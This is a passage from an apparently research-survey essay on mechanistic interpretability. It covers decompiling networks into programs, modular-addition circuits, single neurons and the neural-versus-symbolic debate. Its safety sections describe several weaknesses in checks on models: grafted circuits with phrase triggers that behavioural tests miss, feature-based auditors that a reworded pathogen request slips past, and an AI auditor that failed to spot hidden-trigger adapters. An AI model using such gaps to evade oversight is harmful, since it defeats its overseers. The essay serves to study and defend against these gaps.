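Simple maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. One plausible program has a variable that records whether to carry a 1. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and its carry value is replaced with the one from the source, 18 + 11 = 29, which has none, the answer should become 81. Rotations could not reliably locate such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions could. By the usual standard, that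 would count as finding the carry.

The researchers then deleted those two dimensions. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12%. The model apparently has one direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and another that shifts the answer by 10, but does not normally use the first to control the second, a connection the map had introduced. A model can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the small drop is strong evidence against this carry variable but not proof.

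The same method also worked for a rule that nobody would expect a language model to follow. In Pythia-1b, the researchers found a map under which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Under the model's real rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs, sentences already lie in the region of the two-dimensional space that produces the correct verb form. For the invented rule, the direction that separates the sentences is at right angles to the direction that changes the verb. Researchers can therefore check this geometry as well as intervention accuracy.

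### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as when 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. It is one of the best-studied tasks in this field, but researchers still disagree about whether networks that perform it perfectly all use the same algorithm.

Neel Nanda and co-workers published the first detailed account in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and found that it represents each number a as a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa). The angle w is a multiple of 360°/113, and the network uses five such multiples. It combines two numbers by multiplying their coordinates, because

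cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

Each possible answer c then gets a score proportional to cos w(a + b − c), added up over the five circles. The score is highest when c is the right answer.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and co-workers described a second method. The network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies at the angle w(a + b)/2, give or take half a turn, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Doubling the angle gives the sum. On an ordinary clock face, where w is 30°, three pairs that add up to 6 show the difference:

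| a, b | Angles | Length after multiplying (Clock) | Length of the midpoint (Pizza) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 60°, 120° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1, 5 | 30°, 150° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 6 | 0°, 180° | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction, so a Pizza network needs other circles on which the two numbers are not opposite. The two methods can therefore give the same answers with different scores. In a Pizza network, the winning margin on each circle should shrink as a and b move apart. Zhong and co-workers used this difference to classify networks. Transformers with ordinary attention tended towards Clock, and those with attention fixed to be uniform tended towards Pizza. Others were in between or ran several methods in parallel.

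The Pizza account did not specify exactly how the MLP gets from the midpoint to the doubled angle. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), by Chun Hei Yip and co-workers, explains this step. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles used to approximate the area under a curve, and together the neurons approximate an integral with the right value.

Other researchers then questioned whether there were two algorithms. Gavin McCracken and co-workers argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the various solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial information about it. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), by Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and co-workers, argues that networks with uniform attention and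 networks with learned attention learn geometrically equivalent representations, so even the more detailed contrast between Clock and Pizza would not separate the two kinds of network.

Part of this disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm should include. The description "place the numbers on circles, combine them, and add up the evidence" fits all of these networks. A more detailed program is worth the extra detail only if it correctly specifies something the general one leaves open, such as how the scores depend on a − b.

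### Comparing networks without describing them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to decide whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying that interpretation. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can check every such network, so they sample. Starting from network 1, they change components that play no part in the task, which should give a variant with the same interpretation. They then ask whether network 1's internal vectors are closer to the variant's or to network 2's. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn each network's vectors into the other's. They repeat the comparison starting from network 2. If the two networks have different interpretations, each should always be closer to its own variant.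 If they share one, the variant should win only about half the time. With s as the total number of wins for the variants over n rounds of two comparisons, the measure is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Two wins in every round give a congruity of 0, and an average of one win gives 1.

To test the measure on known cases, the researchers wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list, and two count. They made 100 different transformers for each program, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between transformers made from the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the measure also detected the broader similarity among programs that sort.

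Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could interpret Pythia-160M and apply the interpretation to Pythia-2.8B. But two pairs of models from different families were unexpectedly similar, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

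The method also depends on knowing which components play no part in the task. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva took this information from earlier circuit studies, but the XOR results suggest that a network may have many circuits that work equally well. The method also assumes that a linear comparison is appropriate. That comparison would probably assign different interpretations to Tracr's sorting model and the compressed version that re-encodes target positions along a single line, because no linear map can turn that line back into separate dimensions. Whether the two interpretations really differ depends on how much the encoding matters to the person asking.

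### Judging a claimed decompilation

The first thing to check is where the program and the network disagree. If they agree on 99% of inputs, the errors may be scattered at random, or the program may always be wrong about one rare kind of input. The strength of the evidence depends on which inputs the researchers sampled, whether they included kinds not used to fit the program, and whether the program also predicted the results of interventions. The program may also leave out some of the network's internal computation. If deleting everything the program mentions barely affects the network, as with Llama's supposed carry, then the network does the task some other way.

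A program's length matters because a long enough program can match any network on a finite task. A table of every input and output matches exactly but explains nothing. Adding a special rule for each exception can also make a program exact, but Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that a simpler program with a few errors may explain a network better. The length should include any weight tables and small neural networks inside the program. It should also include the map that connects the program to the network, because in the Pythia experiments the program had a single variable and the map did the real computation. Nobody has a principled rule for how much accuracy to give up for a simpler program, so researchers should report both accuracy and complexity.

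Finally, the program that researchers find depends on the primitives they chose. D-RASP uses a hand-written library of primitives, and Méloux and colleagues considered only logic gates, so their search could not discover that a network uses angles on a circle. Nanda and co-workers could describe their network briefly because they had sines and cosines available. With a library of comparisons and counts, they might have needed pages of code for the same weights. If the researchers chose the primitives after looking at the network, a short program is weaker evidence than it seems, and the best check is to try the same primitives on networks that did not influence the choice.

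## Whether neural and symbolic are two kinds or ends of a scale

People can agree that a program accurately describes a network and still disagree about whether the network is symbolic. On what we can call the implementation view, neural and symbolic systems are different kinds of thing, and a network that runs a program is just one way to build a symbolic machine. On the scale view, a system is more symbolic the better a program describes it. On the mixture view, whether a system is neural or symbolic is several questions, and their answers may differ.

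### The implementation view

The classic statement is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Connectionism was the name for modelling the mind with neural networks. They defended the older "Classical" view that thinking consists of operations on symbols that have parts. Their main argument is that thought is systematic. For example, anybody who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. This makes sense if the thought has parts that the mind can rearrange. If each thought were a separate unit in a network, a mind could easily have one without the other.

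Fodor and Pylyshyn readily accepted that networks can implement Classical machines, as did the connectionists they criticized. Their example was the VAX, a computer of the time. Its circuits form a network in which excitation spreads between elements that switch at a threshold, but at the level where it processes representations, it is an ordinary computer. A Tracr model would be a similar case. On this view, compiling a program into a transformer shows that transformers are general-purpose hardware, but not how trained transformers work.

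Fodor and Pylyshyn also rejected several common ways of drawing the line:

- **Explicit rules.** A Classical machine can have its whole program wired in. Only its data structures, the things it operates on, have to be explicit.
- **All-or-nothing steps.** A rule system can use continuously varying quantities to decide which rule to apply, as many expert systems did.
- **Location.** Neighbouring symbols in an expression can be far apart in a VAX's physical memory.

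By their standard, the x-counter is a doubtful case of a symbolic system because its variables, such as `is_x`, have no parts, even though people wrote its program. The ALTA program for SCAN is a much clearer case because it builds a tree for each command and then works through the branches.

Gary Marcus made a related objection in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), that networks trained in the usual way lack true variables. Suppose a simple network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, but all the training examples are even, so they end in 0. Given 1111, a person who had seen the same examples would answer 1111, but the network answers 1110. A weight's gradient is the error signal at the receiving unit times the input, and the last input was 0 in every example, so training never changed the weights leading out of that input unit. The last output unit learned only to give 0. The network learned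 what to do with each digit separately instead of learning that the output equals the input, whatever the input is. Compiling a copying program into a network would not answer this objection, because the programmer would have supplied the variable.

One reply, from Chater and Oaksford's *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), is that many connectionists had already tried to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Eric Lormand objected to the idea that a network with such representations would be nothing new. He distinguished implementing some system of structured symbols from implementing a particular system that somebody already had in mind. A trained network could implement a system that nobody had thought of, and we would have to study the network to find out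 what that system was.

### The scale view

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that symbolic programs are good models of people who consciously follow rules, such as a beginner solving physics problems, but not of an expert's intuition. He proposed that intuition works like a network in which each concept is a pattern over many units. In one model of English verbs, "go" is a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". He held that exact laws apply only to the units, and that any description in terms of concepts is incomplete, informal or imprecise, much as classical mechanics only approximates quantum mechanics.

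Smolensky called the two approaches incompatible rather than ends of a scale, because an exact and complete program at the level of concepts would refute his hypothesis about the system it described. He also gave little weight to the fact that computers and networks can simulate each other. A Python program that simulates a network has symbols for weights and activations, but not for concepts such as "verb".

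His criterion nevertheless suggests a scale, because descriptions can fall short by different amounts. The program for the x-counter includes everything that matters to its answers. The recovered D-RASP programs disagree with their networks on up to 10% of inputs. Nobody knows how closely the best readable program would match a large language model.

Smolensky later helped build compilers himself. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) studies a task that critics had long thought unsuited to networks. The prompt contains one example of a pattern, such as "the program was translated by a compiler" becoming "translated (a compiler, the program)". Given "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", the network should write "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The researchers mainly used random symbols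 so knowing English would not help.

Their solution is a production system, a list of rules that each pair a condition with an action. Variables occupy parts of the residual stream. Attention tests a rule's condition by matching a query against a key, and carries out the action by transferring a value. The compiled transformer uses a discrete form of attention and has no MLP layers, since the task only requires copying symbols to new places. The production-system language can express any computable function. But Smolensky and colleagues stress that their results are about what transformers can compute, not what they learn. If trained language models used similar mechanisms, Smolensky and colleagues would say this vindicated symbolic theory. That finding would fit the implementation view about as well as the scale view.

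*Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?* (Poggio and Buchet, 2026) goes further and describes training itself as a search for programs, with keys as conditions, values as instructions and gradient descent as the programmer. It bases this on a proof that such a machine can run any program, given enough time and memory. The proof concerns what the architecture can run, not what training finds.

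A stronger argument starts from the number of weights. Ronald DeVore and co-workers proved in 1989 that approximating every function of d inputs to within an error ε takes at least on the order of

ε^(−d/r)

parameters, where r measures how smooth the functions are. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, ten inputs require about 100,000 parameters and a hundred inputs require about 10⁵⁰. Image classifiers handle many thousands of inputs with far fewer parameters than that, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. An obvious candidate is that the functions consist of small, reusable steps, like those of a program. InceptionV1 seems to work this way in places: its car detector combines the outputs of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies.

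The argument shows that structure exists, but not that a short program describes it. A function made of a billion small steps, too many for anyone to read, could also avoid the bound.

### Kautz's six hybrids

If the labels mix several questions, then hybrids should be hard to place between them, and they are. The best-known attempt to sort them is by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, in *The Third AI Summer* (2022):

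| How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|
| A network turns symbols into other symbols | Machine translation |
| A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo, whose search uses networks to judge positions |
| A network turns raw input into symbols for a program to reason about | Answering questions about pictures |
| A network learns from symbolic knowledge | Learning to integrate formulas from examples that an algebra program produced |
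| Rules shape the structure of a network | Networks whose vectors tie each symbol to its role in a sentence |
| A network contains a symbolic reasoner | Largely a goal for the future |

Sah's grafts come fairly close to a network that contains a symbolic reasoner, and KBANN is a network whose structure comes from rules. Tracr is harder to place because it turns symbolic knowledge into a network without any learning. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* surveys another family of hybrids, programs that can contain small networks. A computer finds these programs by combining symbolic search with gradient descent.

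Kautz's classes are useful for describing how engineers connect components. But a frontier language model and a small transformer that reduces to three lines of D-RASP both belong in the first row, since both turn symbols into symbols. The classification doesn't cover what happens inside the network, which is what the implementation and scale views disagree about.

### Origin, discreteness and program length

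The mixture view replaces the two labels with separate questions. One is who or what produced the system. For a Python program the answer is usually a person, and for a Tracr model it is a person and a compiler. The answer is less informative now that language models can write weights. Astra wrote its Breakout player and its networks for handwritten digits in the same way, but the player implements a short program, and nobody has found one that the digit networks implement.

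Another is whether the system's states are discrete. They always are in a trivial sense, because a digital computer can store only finitely many numbers, so it is more useful to ask how many values each variable needs. We could test this by rounding a variable to fewer and fewer values until the output changes. In the x-counter, `is_x` needs two values. With inputs of up to five letters, `frac_prevs` needs 11, one for each fraction between 0 and 1 with a denominator of 5 or less. A network that places numbers on a circle has no such natural place to stop rounding, although a short formula with sines and cosines describes it.

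Program length is harder to measure. For a network N and a tolerance ε, we want

L(N, ε) = length of the shortest program that disagrees with N on at most a share ε of inputs

This measure is finite for every network, because a program that lists all the weights and multiplies them out agrees with N exactly. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, that program takes up about 2 gigabytes. The interesting question is how much shorter a program can be. Any program researchers find gives only an upper limit, so a failed search does not prove that a network has no short program. The answer also depends on the programming language and the inputs. Since several programs can describe the same network, the shortest may not match its internal steps.

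### What single neurons do

The neuron studies from October and November 2026 are the best evidence on whether each function has its own place in an ordinary language model.

In Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Part of the difference comes from newer models and better tools, and part comes from how a job is defined. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training. Cammarata counts this as one job with offshoots, but somebody else might count two, and he warns that the percentage depends on such decisions.

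Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output rather than at what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the last of the four Gospels. In both cases, it raises the probability of "John". Facts were less localized. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented something related to that fact.

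Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea more quantitatively in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a Qwen model that sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" MLPs. On each pass, they switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations, leaving 7.8%, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in loss in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have no separate experts, and had to keep more of the neurons: 37.9% in the smallest model and 21.5% in the largest.

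Tigges and colleagues also wrote a short description of what each neuron does. A language model given only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with guesses based on its description, and the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. A program made from such descriptions would have to replace all the neurons at once, and the errors might build up.

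Researchers had moved away from analyzing neurons because each one seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Many instead used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as those features, and used neurons to trace circuits.

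These studies suggest that neural networks are not as hopelessly tangled as people once thought. But knowing what the neurons stand for is like having a list of a program's variables without the program. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models down into components and explaining how they interact, but shifted over the past year towards work that can help with safety sooner. He attributes the shift to urgency, so it isn't evidence that the original goal is impossible. It does suggest that a readable program for a frontier model is unlikely soon.

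Developers can also train networks to be tidier. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and co-workers at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. One circuit they found closes a string with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes the two types. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. This is close to what a RASP programmer would write. However, the sparser models were less capable for their size, and the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

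Even clear localization can mislead about what a part does. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated a chip that ran Atari games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were essential to only one game, but it would be a mistake to call any of them the transistor for that game, because the game is a program whose variables and instructions are not visible in individual transistors.

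### Changing one part and nothing else

The last question is whether someone can change one part of the system as intended without affecting the rest. This is easy in the x-counter, where moving a single input weight from the dimension for "token is x" to the dimension for "token is a" gives a network that counts a's. The version that Lindner and colleagues compressed to eight dimensions comes from the same program and does the same task equally well, but the same edit is impossible there because compression removed the dimension for a.

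Results for trained language models are mixed. Astra's edit to Qwen stopped much of its looping by changing 0.016% of the weights, but the edits that Skianis and Likas tested often failed when the prompt was worded differently. Removing knowledge seems to be especially hard. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity facts, and most of the methods seem to have hidden the facts instead of removing them. Individual neurons were more useful for other purposes. Without labelled examples, they detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods.

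### Five systems compared

| System | Produced by | Discrete states? | Shortest known accurate program | Functions localized? | Can parts be edited safely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python program | Usually a person | Usually | The program itself, or a shorter rewrite | Usually, in named functions | Often, with tests |
| Tracr model | A person and a compiler | Nearly, with few values per variable | The source program, such as three lines for the x-counter | Yes, in known coordinates | Yes, until someone compresses it |
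| Grafted language model | Training, plus formulas for the circuit | Only in parts of the circuit | Short for the circuit, unknown for the host | Yes for the circuit, partly for the host | The circuit can be removed, the host is like any language model |
| Decompilable small transformer | Training | No, but whole-number tables sometimes suffice | A few lines, sometimes with tables or a small network | Partly, in the connections that survive pruning | Largely untested |
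| Frontier language model | Training | No | None much shorter than the weights | Partly, with facts spread over many neurons | Sometimes, but not reliably |

The Python program and the frontier model differ in every column, so the everyday labels work well enough for them. The systems in between don't fit on a single scale, because their order changes with the question we ask. By discreteness, the story generator in LM² is more symbolic than the small transformer that finds the most frequent letter, because its neurons output only 0 or 1 while the small transformer works with fractional shares of attention. By program length, the story generator is less symbolic, because nobody has a short program for it, while three lines describe the small transformer.

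This favours the mixture view over a single scale. It does not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the table does not include their test, which is whether the system operates on symbols with parts. That test is best treated as a sixth question, and its answer does not follow from the others either, since a compiled model can fail the test and a trained one might pass it.

### Findings that would count against each view

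Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that systematic thought requires symbols with parts. Their argument would be seriously weakened if a network handled "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" equally well, and did the same for new combinations of words, but careful interventions found no separate parts in it for the dog, the cat and the chasing.

Marcus's claim that trained networks lack true variables is easier to test. Some recovered D-RASP programs use the primitive `k==q`, which matches equal letters. This could describe a general rule or 26 separate facts, one for each letter. Researchers could check by adding a letter that the network never saw in training and giving it a random vector t. Its attention score with itself would be t W_QK tᵀ. If W_QK acts roughly like the identity matrix, this score is about the squared length of t, and the scores with other letters are usually much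 smaller, so the head would match the new letter without further training. If training only fitted the scores among the original letters, the new letter's score with itself could be anything.

Language models already provide some evidence against Marcus. Smolensky and colleagues report that pretrained models can complete patterns of random symbols, with varying success. Those tests used unfamiliar strings, which are easier to handle than a token the model has never encountered.

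Sudden jumps would count against the scale view. Alethea Power and co-workers reported an apparent example in 2022. A small network learning modular addition first memorized the training pairs and did no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, its accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100%, which is known as grokking. Nanda and co-workers found a more gradual change inside a network of this kind. The method based on circles had been growing well before the jump, and the memorized answers faded afterwards, so for a while the network was partly a lookup table and partly an algorithm.

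A decompiled program can approximate a network well and still have a match accuracy close to zero, because a match requires agreement at every position. If a program were right at 90% of positions and its errors were independent, it would match on only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of inputs with 50 positions. The near-zero match accuracy for some networks in the decompilation results therefore doesn't establish a sharper divide between neural and symbolic. Scores for individual positions would show whether those networks have no approximate program.

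The mixture view would be less useful if measuring one property were nearly always enough to predict the others. The weight-sparse transformers are some evidence that the properties are closely linked, since forcing weights to zero made both functions more localized and circuits smaller. The unlearning results are evidence against a close link, because readable neurons did not guarantee that people could remove knowledge from a model. Nobody has yet measured all of these properties across a large and varied set of trained networks.

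## Which safety evidence survives translation between program and weights

Suppose a developer has good evidence that a program is safe, compiles the program into a network and wants to rely on the same evidence. Or suppose the evidence is about a network, and the developer replaces the network with a program decompiled from it. Whether the evidence still counts depends on what it assumes:

| Evidence | Assumes | After compiling | After decompiling |
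|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about a program | That this program is what runs | Holds if the compiler's conditions are met and the property tolerates small errors | Holds of the original network only where program and network agree |
| Behavioural tests | That inputs in use resemble the tested ones | Old scores hold where outputs agree; anyone can rerun the tests | The same |
| Finding about internals | That a variable has a known place and the system uses it | The compiler supplies the places | Holds only if the program is faithful |
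| Argument from training | That a particular training process produced the system | Doesn't apply to weights that people wrote | Holds as far as the program matches the network |

### A proof about the x-counter

We can use `frac_prevs`, the x-counting program, as an alarm that is on whenever the output exceeds 0.1. For inputs of up to five letters, we can easily prove that the alarm is on exactly when an x has appeared at the current position or earlier. At each position, the program averages the letters so far, counting each x as 1 and every other letter as 0. The average is 0 if there is no x, and at least 1/5 if there is one, because there are at most five letters.

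The compiled weights have this property only if Tracr translated the program correctly. Lindner and colleagues explain why each type of block works, but they do not formally prove that the whole compiler is correct. Such explanations can contain errors. A forum user found that their method for combining two selectors with "and" was wrong in an early draft.

The input must also start with the marker, use only the letters a, b, c and x, and contain at most five letters, because the compiled model has no dimension for the position of a sixth. The model must run without layer normalization.

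Attention has to be sharp enough too. In the program, an x later in the input has no effect on the current position, but softmax always gives it a small share. The worst case for a false alarm is the first letter of "a x x x x". If s is the number by which Tracr multiplies the attention scores, the output there is

4 / (e^s + e^(s/2) + 4)

where the terms in the denominator come from the a, the marker and the four x's. Tracr uses s = 100, which is far more than the alarm needs:

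| s | Output at the a | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 10⁻⁴³ | Off |
| 5 | 0.024 | Off |
| 3 | 0.14 | On, wrongly |

The last condition concerns rounding. A property is much more likely to survive compiling if it leaves a margin for error. The 16-bit format common in language models stores 1/5 as about 0.2002, which makes no difference to an alarm with a threshold of 0.1. A stricter property, such as the output being exactly 0 until the first x, might not survive. It holds in the program, but in the compiled network in the example above, the output is about 10⁻⁴³, and whether a computer rounds that to 0 depends on its settings.

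For a model this small, we could avoid trusting the compiler by running the network on all 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 possible inputs. This would prove the property for the software and hardware used in the test.

Compression invalidates the original proof. A compressed x-counter can still do its task well on average, but the alarm requires a limit on the error for every input. Further training also invalidates the proof, because gradient descent can change any weight, including the ones that make attention sharp. The alarm may still work perfectly after either change, but the developer has to establish this again, and can't do so by running every input once a model has a realistic vocabulary.

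### Guaranteed and observed carries

The arithmetic circuit that Sah grafted into Granite and Qwen is a real case of the same problem. To decide how much to carry, the circuit compares a number with thresholds at 9.5, 19.5, 29.5 and so on. The correct number is always whole, so it is at least 0.5 from the nearest threshold, and an error below 0.5 can't change the carry. Sah derived limits on the error for numbers up to 81:

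| Arithmetic in the circuit | Worst-case error | Are carries exact? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Below 0.15 | Guaranteed |
| 32-bit, with weights stored in 16 bits | Below 0.24 | Guaranteed |
| TF32, a faster and less precise mode | Below 0.31 | Guaranteed |
| 16-bit | 1.43 | Guaranteed only for numbers up to 28 |

At 16 bits, the error bound allows an 80 to come out as about 78.6. That is below the threshold of 79.5, so the carry would be 7 instead of 8. The 16-bit error was never that large in Sah's tests, but they don't rule it out in other cases. Granite's graft failed one of five checks on difficult carries at 16 bits and passed all five at 32 bits.

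The guarantee also depends on how other people run the model. Developers routinely store weights in 8 or 4 bits to save memory. When Sah did this to the circuit, errors reached 37 and 81, making the arithmetic useless. Compressing only the host model and keeping the circuit at 32 bits preserved perfect arithmetic in Qwen. A common speed setting that approximates some operations also breaks the exact zeros that keep the circuit inactive on ordinary text. The proofs themselves are written by hand. Sah's scripts check the constants and try particular cases, which Sah notes is not the same as a machine-checked proof.

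### Boards that cannot occur

A proof about a decompiled program applies to the network only on inputs where the program and the network agree, so we need to know which inputs those are.

The programs decompiled from the Breakout networks written by Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 matched those networks in every game state that Goworek and colleagues tested. The units that choose a move in Astra's network have weights of 200 to 1,000 and always switch fully on or off, so programs decompiled from it match it even on boards that could never occur in a game. The corresponding weights in Opus's network are only about 3 in size, too small to force every unit fully on or off, so rules can reproduce that network exactly only on boards that can occur.

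This does not matter when playing Breakout, but it adds a premise to a safety case. A proof about a program decompiled from Opus's network would apply to the network only if the network never receives an impossible board, and a broken sensor or an attacker might supply one.

Even on possible boards, the evidence for agreement comes from a test. If the 49,189 states were independent draws from those that occur in use, finding no mismatches would give 95% confidence that the true mismatch rate is below 3/49,189, or about one in 16,000. States from the same game are not independent, so the real bound is weaker.

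### Passing tests after translation

A test score can carry over in a similar way. If a network fails on a share p of inputs and a program disagrees with it on a share q, then the program fails on at most p + q. Suppose a network fails on one in a thousand inputs, and a decompiled program just reaches the 90% match accuracy that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues count as success. We can then conclude only that the program fails on at most 10.1% of inputs. It is therefore sensible to rerun the tests, which usually takes little effort. Sah did this after grafting, and on 80 safety prompts, both models still refused every harmful request.

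Rerunning tests doesn't reveal behaviour that the tests never trigger. Sah's calculator circuits stay inactive on ordinary text, as intended. But someone could graft in a harmful circuit that activates only on a particular phrase, and Sah concludes that behavioural benchmarks cannot reliably detect it. Inspecting the weights might reveal it, since this kind of graft changes the model's dimensions and leaves large blocks of zeros and some extreme constants. Sah also recommends publishing cryptographic fingerprints of the weight files so users can check whether anyone has changed them.

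### Findings read from a stand-in

Tracr labels the internals of the models it compiles. For large language models, researchers often study a partial translation instead. They train a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, a similar network that imitates an MLP layer, and look at which of its features are active. Their findings describe this substitute network and apply to the original model only if the substitute is accurate.

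*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests how well these findings hold when the input is reworded. In one example, a safety auditor sees features about cultivating a pathogen and blocks the request. After a minor rewording, the strongest features are about workplace culture, so the same auditor would let the request through.

The effect was measured as the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after the rewording, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. In the worst layer of GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym reduced this overlap to 0.27, so only 8 or 9 of the 20 features remained. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap was 0.05, or about 2 features. Most of the other stand-ins, for models from Google, Meta and others, had higher worst-layer overlaps,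 from 0.46 to 0.70 after one synonym.

Some of this instability belongs to the models. GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the one-word replacements, and an accurate stand-in should change when the model does. To separate the two causes, Ladner and Althoff looked for the largest possible gap between a layer and its stand-in. They enclosed the vectors for the reworded inputs in a continuous region and used a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, to find a δ such that

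|layer(h) − stand-in(h)| ≤ δ

in every coordinate, for every h in the region. For the autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 1, they proved a δ below 1. That is about as large as the changes that rewording causes in the residual stream itself, so it isn't very reassuring. Later layers were worse. Training an autoencoder specifically to pass this check reduced the proven gap by about 90% at layer 6, but only 2 or 3 of its top 20 features provably stayed the same. The verifiers also can't yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model, so each result covers one layer.

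Guarantees of this type are also possible for circuits inside trained networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in vision networks and prove that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than agreement on a sample of inputs, but it covers only the chosen region.

### Finding the tampered model

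Reading weights directly avoids the need for a stand-in. Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could audit language models this way, without running any code. In one experiment, they trained small models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them so that a particular keyword would make them write gibberish. In another, they used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Harmless adapters made the model talk as if to a child or act gloomy, while malicious ones made it lie or run a scam. Astra always saw a pair and had to say which was the bad one:

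| Bad member of the pair | Astra correct | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that lies or scams | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32, and 17 of 32 with more reasoning | 89% and 43% |

Astra never found the trigger or described what the tampered model would do. In the model poisoned throughout training, it noticed that some very rare tokens had trained vectors, while in the clean model those vectors looked untouched. It mistook these tokens for the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. When the poisoning came at the end of training, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that somebody had trained the model to stop writing early.

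The task was also easier than a real audit. Astra could compare two models, one of which was known to be bad, whereas an inspector will often have a single model and no idea whether anything is wrong with it. An audit like this could justify investigating a model further, but it gives very little reason to trust a model that looks normal, especially since Astra did no better than guessing on hidden triggers in adapters.

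### Where the system came from

Some safety arguments depend on a system's history. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't give detailed instructions for making a weapon because the training data contained none. The argument holds only if the developer knows what was in the data and nobody has changed the weights since training.

Evidence about what the training data left out can't apply to a Tracr model, which has no training data, but worries about what training might have taught the model by accident don't apply either. In a language model with a grafted circuit, this evidence covers the host model but not the circuit. Translation doesn't necessarily weaken the evidence. The story generator in LM² got its weights from training before a compiler put them in the host, so what its training data left out is just as relevant to the compiled copy. A decompiled program also inherits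 the network's gaps in knowledge to the extent that it matches the network.

A model's training history is hard to recover from its weights. When the two models in the audit were an original and a version with extra training, Astra rarely identified which came later. A safety argument based on how a model was trained therefore needs trustworthy records of that training.

A generalization bound is a more mathematical version of this evidence. It puts an upper limit on the error a training procedure is likely to produce on new inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) contrast such statistical guarantees with their aim of proving something about one particular set of trained weights.

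### Proofs about trained networks

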